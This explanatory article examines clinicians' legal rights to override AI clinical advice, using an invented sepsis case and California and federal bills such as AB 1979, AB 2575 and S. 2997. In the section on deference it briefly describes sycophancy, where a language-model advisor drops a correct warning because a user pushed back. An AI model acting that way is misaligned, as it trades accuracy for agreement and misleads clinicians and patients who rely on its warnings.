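# Clinicians' legal right to override AI advice, and how an AI advisor should defer

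## What is a professional override right?

A professional override right is a rule in law, contract or hospital policy that lets a clinician decide against the output of software that predicts, classifies or recommends something about a patient's care. Such a decision is called an override. Some of these rules also protect the clinician from the consequences of an override.

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman who weighs 70 kilograms arrives in an emergency department with a fever, a racing heart and low blood pressure. Software in the hospital's electronic record flags probable sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and recommends 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, which for her is 2.1 litres. The clinician sees in the same record that she has heart failure. A weak heart may not cope with that much fluid, and the excess can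 end up in the lungs. The clinician treats the infection but decides against the rapid fluids.

The recommendation in this case matches real guidance. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) "suggest" at least 30 mL/kg in the first three hours for adults whose sepsis has caused shock or poor blood flow to the tissues. The panel rated the evidence as low-certainty and said clinicians should consider the individual patient when choosing the volume. The guideline therefore leaves room for the clinician's objection, even if the software does not.

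### The software

California legislators considered a definition of "clinical decision support system" for two 2026 bills, AB 1979 and AB 2575. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) defines it as an automated or generative AI system whose outputs inform decisions about "the provision, timing, or course of patient care". This definition covers several quite different kinds of program.

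The oldest kind applies fixed rules. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), an instruction to hospital nurses, describes an alert that appears once the record contains at least one sign of organ dysfunction and at least two SIRS criteria, which are signs of body-wide inflammation such as fever or a fast pulse. A nurse can check exactly why the alert appeared, but the rule doesn't account for heart failure unless someone wrote that into it. Rules also fire too often. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes most alerts in current record systems as clinically irrelevant to the patient, though it draws largely on single sites and national health services.

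Predictive scores come from statistical patterns in past patients' data. One of them, CONCERN, uses patterns in nurses' documentation to rate a patient's risk as green, yellow or red every hour. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death in a randomized study of nearly 60,000 patients. But Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that hospitals across the United States adopted a sepsis model from the records company Epic that later evaluations found much less accurate than marketed. Epic replies that the model improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a second version performs better. Even an accurate score can point to the wrong treatment. The California committee describes a pneumonia model that recommended sending asthmatic patients home because asthmatics in its data had died less often. They had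 died less often because hospitals had given them extra care.

Language-model advisors read free text and return written advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied one called AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Each time a clinician finishes a key field in the record, a general-purpose model reviews the visit so far and returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent physicians. The researchers, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Other language-model tools respond only when asked a question. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*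 (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital, where 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it in five months, mostly to find information and get help with documentation.

An AI advisor, in what follows, is any AI system that gives advice but does not hold the authority to decide.

### Licence, scope of practice, standard of care

A licence is the state's permission to practise a profession, and a licensing board can discipline the person who holds it. The scope of practice is the set of acts the licence permits. A physician may diagnose sepsis and order or withhold fluids. A registered nurse assesses the patient and gives the fluids, normally on a physician's order or under a protocol the hospital has approved. KevinMD's *Nurse-initiated protocols for sepsis* (2025), an opinion piece in favour of such protocols, cites hospitals that already let nurses start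 specified steps of sepsis care on their own.

The standard of care is the care the law expects from a reasonably competent professional in the same circumstances. Guidelines, software outputs and colleagues' practice can all be evidence of that standard, but none of them determines it. A survey cited in *An Evaluation of the Use of Aggressive Fluid Resuscitation* found that 89% of physicians consistently used 30 mL/kg in septic patients with normal heart function, while 39% of practitioners gave less to patients with heart failure. Many practitioners therefore make the same choice as the clinician in the sepsis case. This helps to show that the decision was reasonable but doesn't prove it, because a common practice can still be careless.

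### Four meanings of "the right to override"

People use the phrase for at least four things:

- Authority to decide: whose decision settles whether the woman gets 2.1 litres of fluid.
- Protection from punishment: whether the employer may dismiss, discipline or mark down the clinician for that decision. Punishment for using a protected right is retaliation.
- Allocation of liability: who answers in court if the decision harms her, whether the clinician, the hospital or the software's developer.
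- Practical ability: whether the clinician can actually depart from the output, given the screen, the staffing and the time available.

Lawmakers can treat the parts of an override right separately. The April 2026 draft of California's AB 2575 put notice of the authority to override in the state's health code, the ban on retaliation in its labour code and the liability rule in its civil code. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) lists the bill as vetoed.

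A clinician can have one of these without another. Suppose the clinician in the sepsis case is a physician, and under hospital policy the physician's judgement prevails. She has the authority, but the hospital also tracks how many of her flagged patients received the full volume and puts the figure in her annual review, so every justified exception counts against her. The California Nurses Association (2026) alleges "discipline, performance penalties, or workload consequences" for clinicians who deviate from automated guidance. The union was campaigning for AB 2575 when it wrote this, and its allegation does not establish how often such penalties occur.

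Now suppose the hospital promises never to punish a nurse for refusing. The nurse declines to hang the bag of fluid and isn't punished, but the supervisor asks a colleague to do it, and the patient still gets the fluid.

Liability is separate from both. Even if the physician has the final say and a supportive employer, the family can sue if the woman dies of shock. The employer's promise does not bind the court, which will ask whether a reasonably competent physician would have withheld the fluid. Following the alert would not have removed the risk of a lawsuit, because if the fluid had filled the woman's lungs, the family could have asked why the physician ignored her heart failure.

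Practical ability is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it depends more on software settings and working conditions than on stated policy. A hospital can give physicians the final say and still configure a hard stop, which blocks an order until some condition is met. If the condition is a second physician's signature and the only other physician is in surgery, the first physician has the authority to override but can't place the order. Practical ability also depends on having time to evaluate the advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, treats software that raises a sepsis alarm as a regulated device, partly because a clinician facing a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow automated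 advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This classification puts duties on the manufacturer but gives clinicians no rights.

The ability can also exist without the authority. A nurse alone at the bedside can leave the bag unhung, whatever the policy is.

Some of the public argument arises because people use the same words for different items on this list. A coalition letter published by the California Hospital Association states that health care professionals already "retain full oversight and responsibility". The California Nurses Association objects that clinicians cannot "independently evaluate or easily override" what the software produces. Both statements could be true of the same hospital, since the hospitals are describing authority and the nurses are describing practical ability.

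### Why a nurse's position differs

A real case similar to the invented one shows the difference. Scientific American describes Adam Hart, an experienced nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid volume.

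It is unclear what Hart overrode. If it was only the algorithm, he contradicted software, and no person's authority was at stake. But the hospital had attached a protocol to the flag, and a nurse who departs from a protocol departs from the employer's policy. The protocol may also be what permits the nurse to start treatment without a new order, in which case the nurse cannot simply replace it with a preferred plan. If a physician had ordered the fluids, Hart would have been refusing a colleague licensed to make that decision.

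Physicians and nurses also have different remedies. A physician who rejects the recommendation can order another treatment instead, as the physician in Nevada did. Hart could refuse and object, but he could not prescribe dopamine. A nurse's override is usually a refusal plus a request that somebody else decide.

A nurse's discretion depends on what the hospital requires in response to an alert. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023, describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center who was sure that a sepsis alert had failed to account for her patient's leukaemia. By her account, hospital rules obliged her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override. Northern Light Health instructs the nurse only to notify the provider, receive direction and document the call, so a nurse who disbelieves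 the alert must make a call but is not yet told to give fluids. Device regulation does not distinguish between nurses and physicians in this way, since the FDA counts both registered nurses and physicians as health care professionals.

### Deference in action and deference in judgement

The clinician's rights are separate from how the software behaves after the clinician rejects its advice. The software can defer in action, by leaving the decision to the clinician and not obstructing it, or in judgement, by changing its stated view to match the clinician's.

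An advisor can defer to a clinician's decision without withdrawing its own advice. In the sepsis case, it would let the smaller fluid order through at once and record the clinician's reason, but keep its sepsis warning in place. It might add a note that the volume is below the guideline's and that the patient's blood pressure needs another check soon. AI Consult works roughly this way. Clinicians must view and acknowledge a red warning before they continue, which makes it a very light hard stop, but they don't have to agree with it. Korom and colleagues describe all final decisions as the clinician's, and the design doesn't require the model to withdraw its warning first.

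An advisor that changes its view because of new evidence is not deferring in judgement. If the clinician tells it about heart failure that was missing from the patient's record, the advisor should recommend less fluid. Its estimate of how likely the patient is to have sepsis should barely change, because heart failure affects how much fluid she can tolerate but is little evidence of whether she has an infection. If the advisor responded to the clinician's refusal by calling sepsis unlikely, it would be giving way to the clinician's rank or confidence without a medical reason.

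Older software, such as a fixed rule or a risk score, usually gives the same output for the same data, however firmly anybody disagrees. A language model in conversation can drop a correct warning because the user pushed back. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Warnings can also be lost over time. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* describes adaptive systems that use clinicians' earlier overrides to adjust which alerts appear. This cuts useless alerts when the overrides were sound, but when they were mistaken, the software stops showing alerts in cases where a warning would have helped.

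### Whether the decision is correct

A clinician who has the right to decide can still decide wrongly, and in the sepsis case the medicine is unsettled. The clinician's concern is about a real danger. According to KevinMD, a rapid infusion can kill a patient in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood. Yet *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* reports many studies in which patients with heart failure or kidney failure had no more complications after the full 30 mL/kg than other patients did. Its explanation is that sepsis widens the blood vessels, which makes room for the extra fluid.

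Studies that compare fluid volumes disagree. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient* (Ward, Acharya and Loschner, 2026) reviews them. One study of septic patients with heart failure, which Acharya led, linked each additional 250 mL in the first six hours to 12% lower mortality, and a meta-analysis of four studies linked restricted volumes to more deaths in hospital. But in a 2024 study of patients who arrived without fluid overload, deaths and discharges to hospice rose almost in line with the volume given. Much of this work is observational. Physicians chose the volumes, often based partly on how ill the patient looked, so the effect of the fluid is hard to separate from that of the illness. *Association Between Preexisting Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction and Fluid Administration* (Powell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 5,278 sepsis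 patients, those with weak pumping function were less likely to receive 30 mL/kg, and found no link between that condition and death in hospital. This is mildly reassuring about giving less fluid, but the study compares patients with and without heart failure, so it cannot show what more fluid would have done for the same people.

The most important factor is probably whether her heart failure is part of her history or is getting worse now. Ward and colleagues cite one retrospective study of septic patients with acutely worsening heart failure, in which those given 10 to 15 mL/kg of fluid had the fewest deaths. For a 70-kilogram woman, that is 700 to 1,050 mL, half the recommended volume or less. If her heart failure is acute, that study supports the clinician. If it is an old and stable diagnosis, much of the evidence favours the software's recommendation. The clinician has the same authority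 to decline the recommendation in either case.

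## Which laws in force protect a clinician's final say?

California's AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and medical practices to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed clinicians who receive AI advice can still exercise independent professional judgement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it became Chapter 854 of that year's statutes.

California's AB 1979 has been enacted but probably hasn't taken effect yet. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), which reproduces the final text, most Californian bills take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed, and the new section on clinical software sets no date of its own. Until it does take effect, clinicians in the state depend on older rules, chiefly the licensing law that allows only people to practise medicine.

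### How AB 1979 narrowed

Assembly member Mia Bonta introduced the bill in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association sponsored it. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) collects the official digest of each version. The rule on clinical software became weaker with almost every revision.

| Version | What the bill required of hospitals, clinics and practices |
|---|---|
| 16 and 19 March | Not to use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
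| 9 April | Not to use AI to replace that judgement |
| 23 April | To ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on software output, and that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| 17 June | The same, except that the professional need only retain the ability to exercise that judgement |
| 2 July | To take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retains that ability, with no rule about decisions that rest solely on software |

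The March wording banned AI used for any activity that takes professional judgement. Deciding how much fluid to give a septic patient with heart failure takes such judgement, so the hospital in the sepsis case might have had to switch off its software.

The wording of 9 April would have let the software recommend 2.1 litres, as long as it did not take the physician's place. It is hard to say when software does that. If a physician accepts every recommendation within two seconds, the software has arguably replaced her judgement even though she still signs the orders. In the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), staff complained that the early versions never defined professional judgement. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April text reports "significant opposition" to the word "replace". It lists the state's hospital and medical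 associations, the health system Kaiser Permanente and the records company Epic among the bill's opponents.

The 23 April version instead restricted the basis for a decision. A hospital would have been in breach if a physician ordered 2.1 litres only because the software recommended it. In this draft, "clinical decision" included assessing patients, teaching families about a condition, handing a patient over to the next clinician, and any other documentation that calls for a professional's expertise. Hospitals still objected. Farouk (2026), writing for the California Hospital Association, urged a no vote in a 19 May letter, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, and argued that AI products are tools that assist clinicians. Opponents also complained that the bill did not distinguish software that informs a decision from software that replaces one.

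The opposition mostly ended at a Senate hearing on 1 July (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Health*, 2026). Bonta accepted the committee's amendments, which removed the definition of "clinical decision" and added "reasonable steps". She told the senators she thought this had "bridged that gap" with her critics. The hospital association, the medical association and Kaiser all moved to neutral. Mark Farouk said hospitals already believed medical professionals should have the final decision, and that his one remaining concern was the definition of a clinical decision support system.

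The nurses' union had hoped for more. Catherine Kennedy, then its president, testified at the hearing that AI should not determine the content of a nurse's handover, because a summary of the chart leaves out what the nurse has seen, touched or smelled. The April list of clinical decisions included handovers, but the list was shortened by June and removed in July.

These changes altered the kind of rule as well as its strength. The March and April versions restricted what software could do, and the 23 April version also required clinicians to think for themselves. The July version restricts what a hospital may do to a clinician who wants to disagree, which is closer to an override right, but it does nothing about clinicians who go along with the software. Bonta's own evidence suggests that this is a gap. She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when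 they had help from a systematically biased model. Nothing in her account suggests that anybody stopped those clinicians from disagreeing, so a law that protected their ability to disagree would not have changed the result.

### What the final text covers

Besides the duty to take reasonable steps, the final text bans hospitals, clinics and practices from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves to licence-holders, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Reasonable efforts are no defence to a breach of this ban.

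Software that flags sepsis and recommends 2.1 litres of fluid does not break the ban, because a clinician still places the order. Software that placed the order itself would break it, and so would a system that told an unlicensed aide to change the rate of an infusion. A nurse-initiated protocol is harder to classify, because the nurse starts fluids after an alert, before any physician has looked at the patient. But the hospital has a good argument that people made the decision, since the nurse is licensed and the hospital approved the protocol in advance.

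The definition of the covered software also changed after the July hearing. Earlier drafts covered any "automated decision system", a term that includes processes derived from data analytics. The final text covers only "an artificial intelligence system" that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. California defines artificial intelligence as a system that can infer, from the input it receives, how to generate its outputs. A fixed-rule sepsis alert arguably does not do this, and if a court agrees, AB 1979 would not help a nurse who doubts such an alert, even though it would help her if the same warning came from a predictive score.

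The duty protects anyone licensed or certified under the division of state law that covers the healing professions, including nurses as well as physicians. Paramedics are probably outside it, since the state certifies them under a different law. The duty also doesn't apply in every workplace. A "group practice" means two or more physicians in a legal partnership or corporation, and a "physician's office" means a physician in solo practice, so a group of psychotherapists with no physician seems to fall outside the duty unless it counts as a clinic. Newsom vetoed a bill on AI in mental health care, SB 903, in the same week.

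Public descriptions of AB 1979 make it sound stronger than it is. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* describes it as ensuring that health care organisations cannot use AI to replace a licensed professional's clinical judgement. That is close to the 9 April wording, which legislators had removed months earlier. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) puts the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", but the text contains no rule about whose call is final. If a nurse and a physician both exercise independent judgement about the fluid and disagree, the answer has to come from their licences and the hospital's policies, not from AB 1979.

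### What "reasonable steps" leaves open

The new section does not define "reasonable steps" or direct any agency to define it. One hospital might add a sentence to its policy manual stating that clinicians may depart from AI advice, and mention it in annual training. Another might let clinicians decline a recommendation with one click and no second signature, check that staff have time to read the alerts, and keep override counts out of performance reviews. Both can claim to have taken reasonable steps, and an inspector would find almost nothing in the statute to show that the first hospital had done too little.

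How far the text protects a clinician depends largely on what it means to retain an "ability". Suppose again that a physician faces a hard stop while the only colleague who could sign is in surgery. She could argue that the hospital has taken away her ability to act on her judgement. The hospital could answer that she has exercised her judgement and is only waiting for a signature. Her argument seems better to me in an emergency, where an hour's delay can decide the outcome, but the text does not require a court to accept it.

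Penalties raise the same problem, because a clinician whose overrides lower her annual review can still override. One can argue that a clinician who could lose her job for overriding has no real ability to do so, and that reasonable steps must therefore include not punishing her. But legislators passed a separate bill, AB 2575, to ban retaliation, which suggests that they did not think AB 1979 already did so. CalMatters (2026) lists AB 2575 as vetoed on the day Newsom signed AB 1979. A clinician would be unwise to rely on AB 1979 to protect her from retaliation by her employer.

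The phrase "acting within their scope of practice", added to the bill in June, makes AB 1979 harder to apply to nurses. A nurse in Melissa Beebe's position at UC Davis could argue that needing a physician's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol prevents her from exercising independent judgement in her own care of the patient. The hospital could reply that the physician supplies the independent judgement, and that replacing a treatment protocol lies outside a nurse's scope. Deciding that leukaemia explains the abnormal readings is part of a nurse's assessment, but ordering a different treatment is not. AB 1979 therefore gives her a fairly good argument that she may assess the patient and object to the protocol, but a weaker argument that she may refuse to follow it.

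Of the four meanings of an override right, AB 1979 mainly covers practical ability and partly covers authority. It does not expressly protect clinicians from punishment, and it does not allocate liability. Azra Bihorac makes a related criticism in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), arguing that naming the clinician as the holder of judgement does not settle what happens when a clinician resists a system that their institution has bought and encourages everyone to use.

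### Who can enforce AB 1979

Amendments removed the penalties for hospitals in stages. Early drafts placed the rule in the state's Health and Safety Code, where a breach of the licensing rules for hospitals and clinics is generally a crime. The California Legislature's *AB 1979* lists the maximum penalty for clinics as a $1,000 fine, 180 days in jail, or both. The version of 23 April also treated violations as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. The July version dropped the unfair-competition clause but still made violations by hospitals and clinics subject to enforcement provisions in their licensing laws. The final version moved the rule to the Business and Professions Code and left those provisions out.

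The remaining clause gives the Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart jurisdiction over violations "by a physician". This is an odd fit because the duties fall on organisations. The clause names a regulator for a physician who runs a solo office but not for a large hospital.

Licensing boards may also seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence. That power suits enforcement of the ban on software that performs clinical functions by itself, but hardly suits enforcement of the duty to take reasonable steps, since a hospital that makes overrides difficult is not practising medicine without a licence. The Medical Board expected only minor costs from both the April and July versions of the bill, apart from possible major litigation costs if the board sought an injunction.

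The final text of AB 1979 preserves any remedy that other law already authorises, so the state health department might still act against a hospital under its general powers. But the text creates no complaint procedure and no express right to sue for a nurse or physician whose hospital ignores the duty.

### Licensing law that predates AI

Some older laws protect the clinician's authority even though they were not written for software. California's Medical Practice Act allows only a licensed "natural person" to practise medicine. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the July text concludes from this that AI may not practise medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients. So even before AB 1979, software could not lawfully have the final say over a diagnosis in California. The board enforces this rule, and also licenses and disciplines the physicians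 who might delegate too much to software.

The rule determines only whether a physician or a program has authority. It does not help a physician whose department head insists on the full 2.1 litres, because the department head is also a licensed natural person. It also does not give a nurse grounds to refuse a physician's order.

Physicians must also meet the standard of care whatever the software recommends. They can cite this duty to justify overriding advice that would be careless to follow, but a careless override would breach it too. For prescription medicines, state law also requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical indication. Because a software alert is not an examination, a physician who prescribed based on an alert alone could break this older law, even though legislators dropped the April rule against decisions based solely on software. The examination can be remote,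 since the Act permits remote care that meets the standard.

### Discipline by algorithm

Newsom also signed a law on 30 September that bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. The law protects workers in general, but it matters for override rights because hospitals can record who follows the software's advice. A hospital would appear to break this law if its system counted a nurse's overrides and automatically issued a warning, but would appear to comply if a manager looked at the count, agreed with it and signed the warning. The law thus limits how employers can punish clinicians for overrides but doesn't forbid the punishment. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and that the two vetoed bills would have protected health care workers.

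Another new statute, SB 503, aims to improve the AI's advice but gives clinicians no new right to reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic, developers and the organisations that deploy their systems must identify, document and mitigate specified risks of biased impact, and the deploying organisations must keep monitoring. If the law works, clinicians will have fewer bad recommendations to reject.

### Federal device law

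Federal law addresses this through rules for software makers. Software that gives clinicians recommendations can be exempt from medical-device regulation only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on it. A program that lists the criteria a patient met and cites the guideline behind its advice is more likely to qualify than one that shows an unexplained score. Sepsis alarms are regulated as devices, partly because clinicians lack time for such a review.

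This condition supports clinicians' practical ability to override AI advice, because it gives manufacturers a commercial reason to show the reasoning behind that advice. The FDA enforces it against manufacturers, and it does not require a hospital to accept a clinician's conclusion. Hospitals may still buy software that fails the condition if the manufacturer meets the requirements for a device. The advice a nurse is least able to check may well come from software that the FDA regulates.

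### Insurance denials

Some states require a human decision at a different point, when an insurer decides whether to pay. According to a vendor's article, Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, Washington's SB 5395 prohibits health insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care during prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of treatment). Only a licensed or qualified health professional may make the final decision to refuse. Utah's SB 319 requires the professionals who make such decisions to base them on independent medical judgement, not on AI recommendations.

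Washington thus applies to insurers a test much like the one California's legislators gave up for hospitals. But these laws leave the final say with the clinician who reviews claims for the insurer. If that reviewer independently agrees with the software, the insurer can still refuse to pay for a treatment, even when the treating physician thinks the software is wrong.

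## What do bills on a right to override propose, and what are the objections?

Two recent American bills were written to stop employers from punishing clinicians who reject AI advice. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), on 9 October 2025. In California, both houses of the legislature passed Assembly member Liz Ortega's AB 2575, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Another California law, AB 1979, which does not expressly ban retaliation, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

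The Senate referred S. 2997 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### What the federal bill requires of hospitals

S. 2997 defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of a clinical decision support system. Its definition of such a system includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as models that learn from data, so a fixed-rule sepsis alert counts. Ordering 700 millilitres of fluid when the software recommends 2.1 litres is plainly an override. Risk scores are harder to classify because they don't recommend treatment. A physician who agrees with a high sepsis score but withholds the fluid has arguably not made a decision contrary to it. If the hospital then punished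 her for ignoring the accompanying protocol, it could argue that no override took place.

The bill covers anyone with a health care licence, registration or certificate, including home health aides, physicians who admit patients to a hospital but aren't employed by it, and professionals who review claims for insurers. A reviewer who thought the software was wrong to recommend a denial could approve the treatment without risking her job, a protection that the Washington law on insurance denials does not give her.

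A hospital that uses the software would have to adopt a policy, and follow it, that does four things:

- It prevents outputs from replacing the independent judgement of professionals acting within their scope of practice.
- It lets those professionals override an output "in a timely manner" if they judge that this is appropriate for the patient, or necessary to comply with the law.
- It lets professionals and their representatives report problems, such as biased outputs that staff often have to override.
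- It forbids the sharing of override data about an identifiable professional.

The second item, the override right itself, depends on what the professional judged at the time, so a later bad outcome does not remove the protection. The words "in a timely manner" would also help a physician delayed by a hard stop, because they cover delay directly, which AB 1979 does not. Nurses gain less, because the right extends only as far as their scope of practice. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluid to a dialysis patient, could have cited the policy to support his refusal, but not to order another treatment.

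Hospitals would also have to train staff in how to use the software, how its developers built it, where it may be biased, how to override it and when an override is appropriate. A hospital could use this training to teach a narrow view of when overrides are appropriate, although the policy leaves each decision to the professional.

Each hospital would need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, and any union representing the professionals would have a seat. The committee would advise on the hospital's policies and meet at least quarterly to review how those policies work. The hospital would have to review the committee's findings but would not have to act on them.

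### The rule on override data

S. 2997 defines override data as any data about whether professionals followed or departed from an output, including metadata and audit logs. The bill bans only sharing this data, so hospitals could still collect it. They could also review how well the software performs and circulate totals that do not reveal who made the decisions. For example, a hospital could circulate a monthly override rate for the whole emergency department, but not for a night shift with one physician, because that would identify the physician.

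The ban has two exceptions. A hospital may tell a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision made in that patient's care. It may also share the data in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings about malpractice, negligence or a breach of the law. If the woman in the sepsis case died and her family sued, the hospital could give the court the log of the physician's override.

The bill makes no exception for ordinary quality review. Suppose a hospital's quality team notices that one physician rejects nearly every sepsis alert and that her patients do worse than her colleagues'. The policy would seem to stop the team from passing her override log to her department head. The head could read the patients' charts instead, but even that may not be allowed, because an order for 700 millilitres is arguably data "related to" a deviation from the software's advice. The bill does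 not define "sharing", so regulators would have to decide whether it includes a conversation between two managers. An AI system that notified a supervisor whenever a named nurse declined its advice would probably break the rule.

This rule would strongly protect clinicians against annual reviews that count overrides, because the reviewer would never see the count. But it would also make it harder for a hospital to notice a clinician whose overrides are usually wrong.

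### Punishment and penalties in the federal bill

The second part of S. 2997 bans adverse employment action against a professional "because" she overrides an output as the first part allows. Adverse actions include dismissal, discipline, a heavier schedule, a lost pay rise, a bad performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. A separate clause protects people who complain about a violation, help an investigation or discuss a possible violation with a co-worker.

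The Department of Health and Human Services would handle complaints about policies, training, committees and override data. The Department of Labor would handle complaints about retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and $769,870 for repeat violations. Clinicians could also sue in federal court for actual damages, including back pay, or for up to three times that amount. The court could also award $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation over an override, and $10,000 to $100,000 for each act of retaliation against a whistleblower, and could temporarily reinstate the clinician during the case. State attorneys general could sue too, and employers could not use an earlier arbitration agreement to keep a retaliation case out of court.

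For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from a federal law protecting aviation whistleblowers. Under that law, an employee must show only that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway.

These protections do not cover a clinician in a malpractice case. The bill expressly leaves patients free to bring malpractice or negligence claims over care that involved an override.

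### How AB 2575 changed

Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026 after health care workers brought her their concerns about AI, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*. The California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. An early draft, which CalMatters reproduces, resembled the federal bill. It protected an override appropriate "in the judgment of the worker" and required hospitals to inform staff about a tool each time they used it. Patients would also have received a plain-language notice.

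A union fact sheet from May, National Nurses United's *A.B. 2575* (2026), described the bill as affirming clinicians' ability to override AI. The June text in LegiScan's *Health care services* (2026) no longer affirmed this expressly, because that month's amendments removed the notice telling workers that they may override an output. The bill still declared that workers should "be free to use their professional judgment" and banned retaliation. GovBuddy reproduces the enrolled text, the version sent to the governor.

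| | Text of 18 June | Enrolled text of 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Information about software | Staff may request an inventory of systems and a summary of each one | No such right |
| Retaliation | Employers may not punish a worker "based solely on" overriding or relying on an output | The same |
| Workers' duties that remain | Meet the standard of care, stay within scope of practice, exercise independent judgement | The same duties, plus obeying the employer's written policies, medical staff bylaws and certain state rules |
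| Policies against overrides | No rule | An employer's requirement to defer to the software does not count as one of these duties |
| Labor Commissioner | Receives complaints | Investigates, orders temporary relief, issues citations and sues, but need not decide whether a worker met a clinical duty |

Under the June text, a nurse could have asked who developed a system, which patients it was meant for, what its known risks were, and how its developers had trained and validated it. Melissa Beebe could have used this to find out whether the sepsis software at UC Davis was suitable for patients with leukaemia. Legislators weakened the right before they removed it. The amendments of 20 August let hospitals pass on whatever the vendor supplied, and limited enforcement to whether a hospital had provided the information, regardless of its accuracy.

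On 28 August the bill failed in the Senate with 18 votes in favour and 10 against, because it needed at least 21 votes in the chamber of 40. Senators agreed to reconsider it, and amendments of the same date deleted the information right. Three days later the bill passed with exactly 21 votes. The deletion probably helped to win the three extra votes, though the record does not show why any senator voted as they did.

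Many clinicians as well as hospitals opposed the bill. The California Medical Association, the state's radiological and pathologists' societies, Kaiser Permanente, Stanford Health Care and the University of California all registered opposition. Nurses' unions and Consumer Watchdog supported the bill, as did the Osteopathic Medical Board of California, which licenses and disciplines osteopathic physicians.

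### Would the bills end the double bind?

In a statement that the Senate's analysts quote, Ortega argues for the bill by saying that employers press workers to defer to systems that may be opaque or wrong, but that workers also face professional and legal blame when they follow advice that fails. Beebe's account of the sepsis protocol at UC Davis is an example of the pressure to defer. Neither the fact sheet nor Ortega's statement includes data on how often employers punish overrides.

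AB 2575 would bar a hospital from disciplining a nurse solely for rejecting the software's advice or solely for relying on it. S. 2997 would protect only overrides, so a hospital could still dismiss a nurse who gave 2.1 litres on the software's recommendation and harmed the patient.

The protection for reliance is weaker than it appears, because AB 2575 preserves the worker's duty to exercise independent judgement. A hospital could answer a complaint by arguing that it had disciplined the nurse for following the recommendation without thinking. A nurse who had checked the patient's history and found the recommendation reasonable would have a good reply, but one who had accepted it in two seconds would not.

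Neither bill protects a clinician from a negligence claim or discipline by a licensing board after she follows bad advice. AB 2575 has a separate clause on the liability of developers and hospitals, but it gives the clinician no immunity. The bills would have relieved the pressure from employers but left most of the legal risk in place.

The word "solely" in AB 2575 may also let employers punish an override when they have another reason for discipline. Suppose a nurse refuses to hang the fluid, argues loudly with the charge nurse and finishes her notes late. If the hospital gives her one warning for all three, the override is not the sole reason, and she may have no claim. Under the burden of proof in S. 2997, she would need to show only that the override contributed to the warning. The hospital would then have to prove that it would have issued the same warning for the argument and the late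 notes alone.

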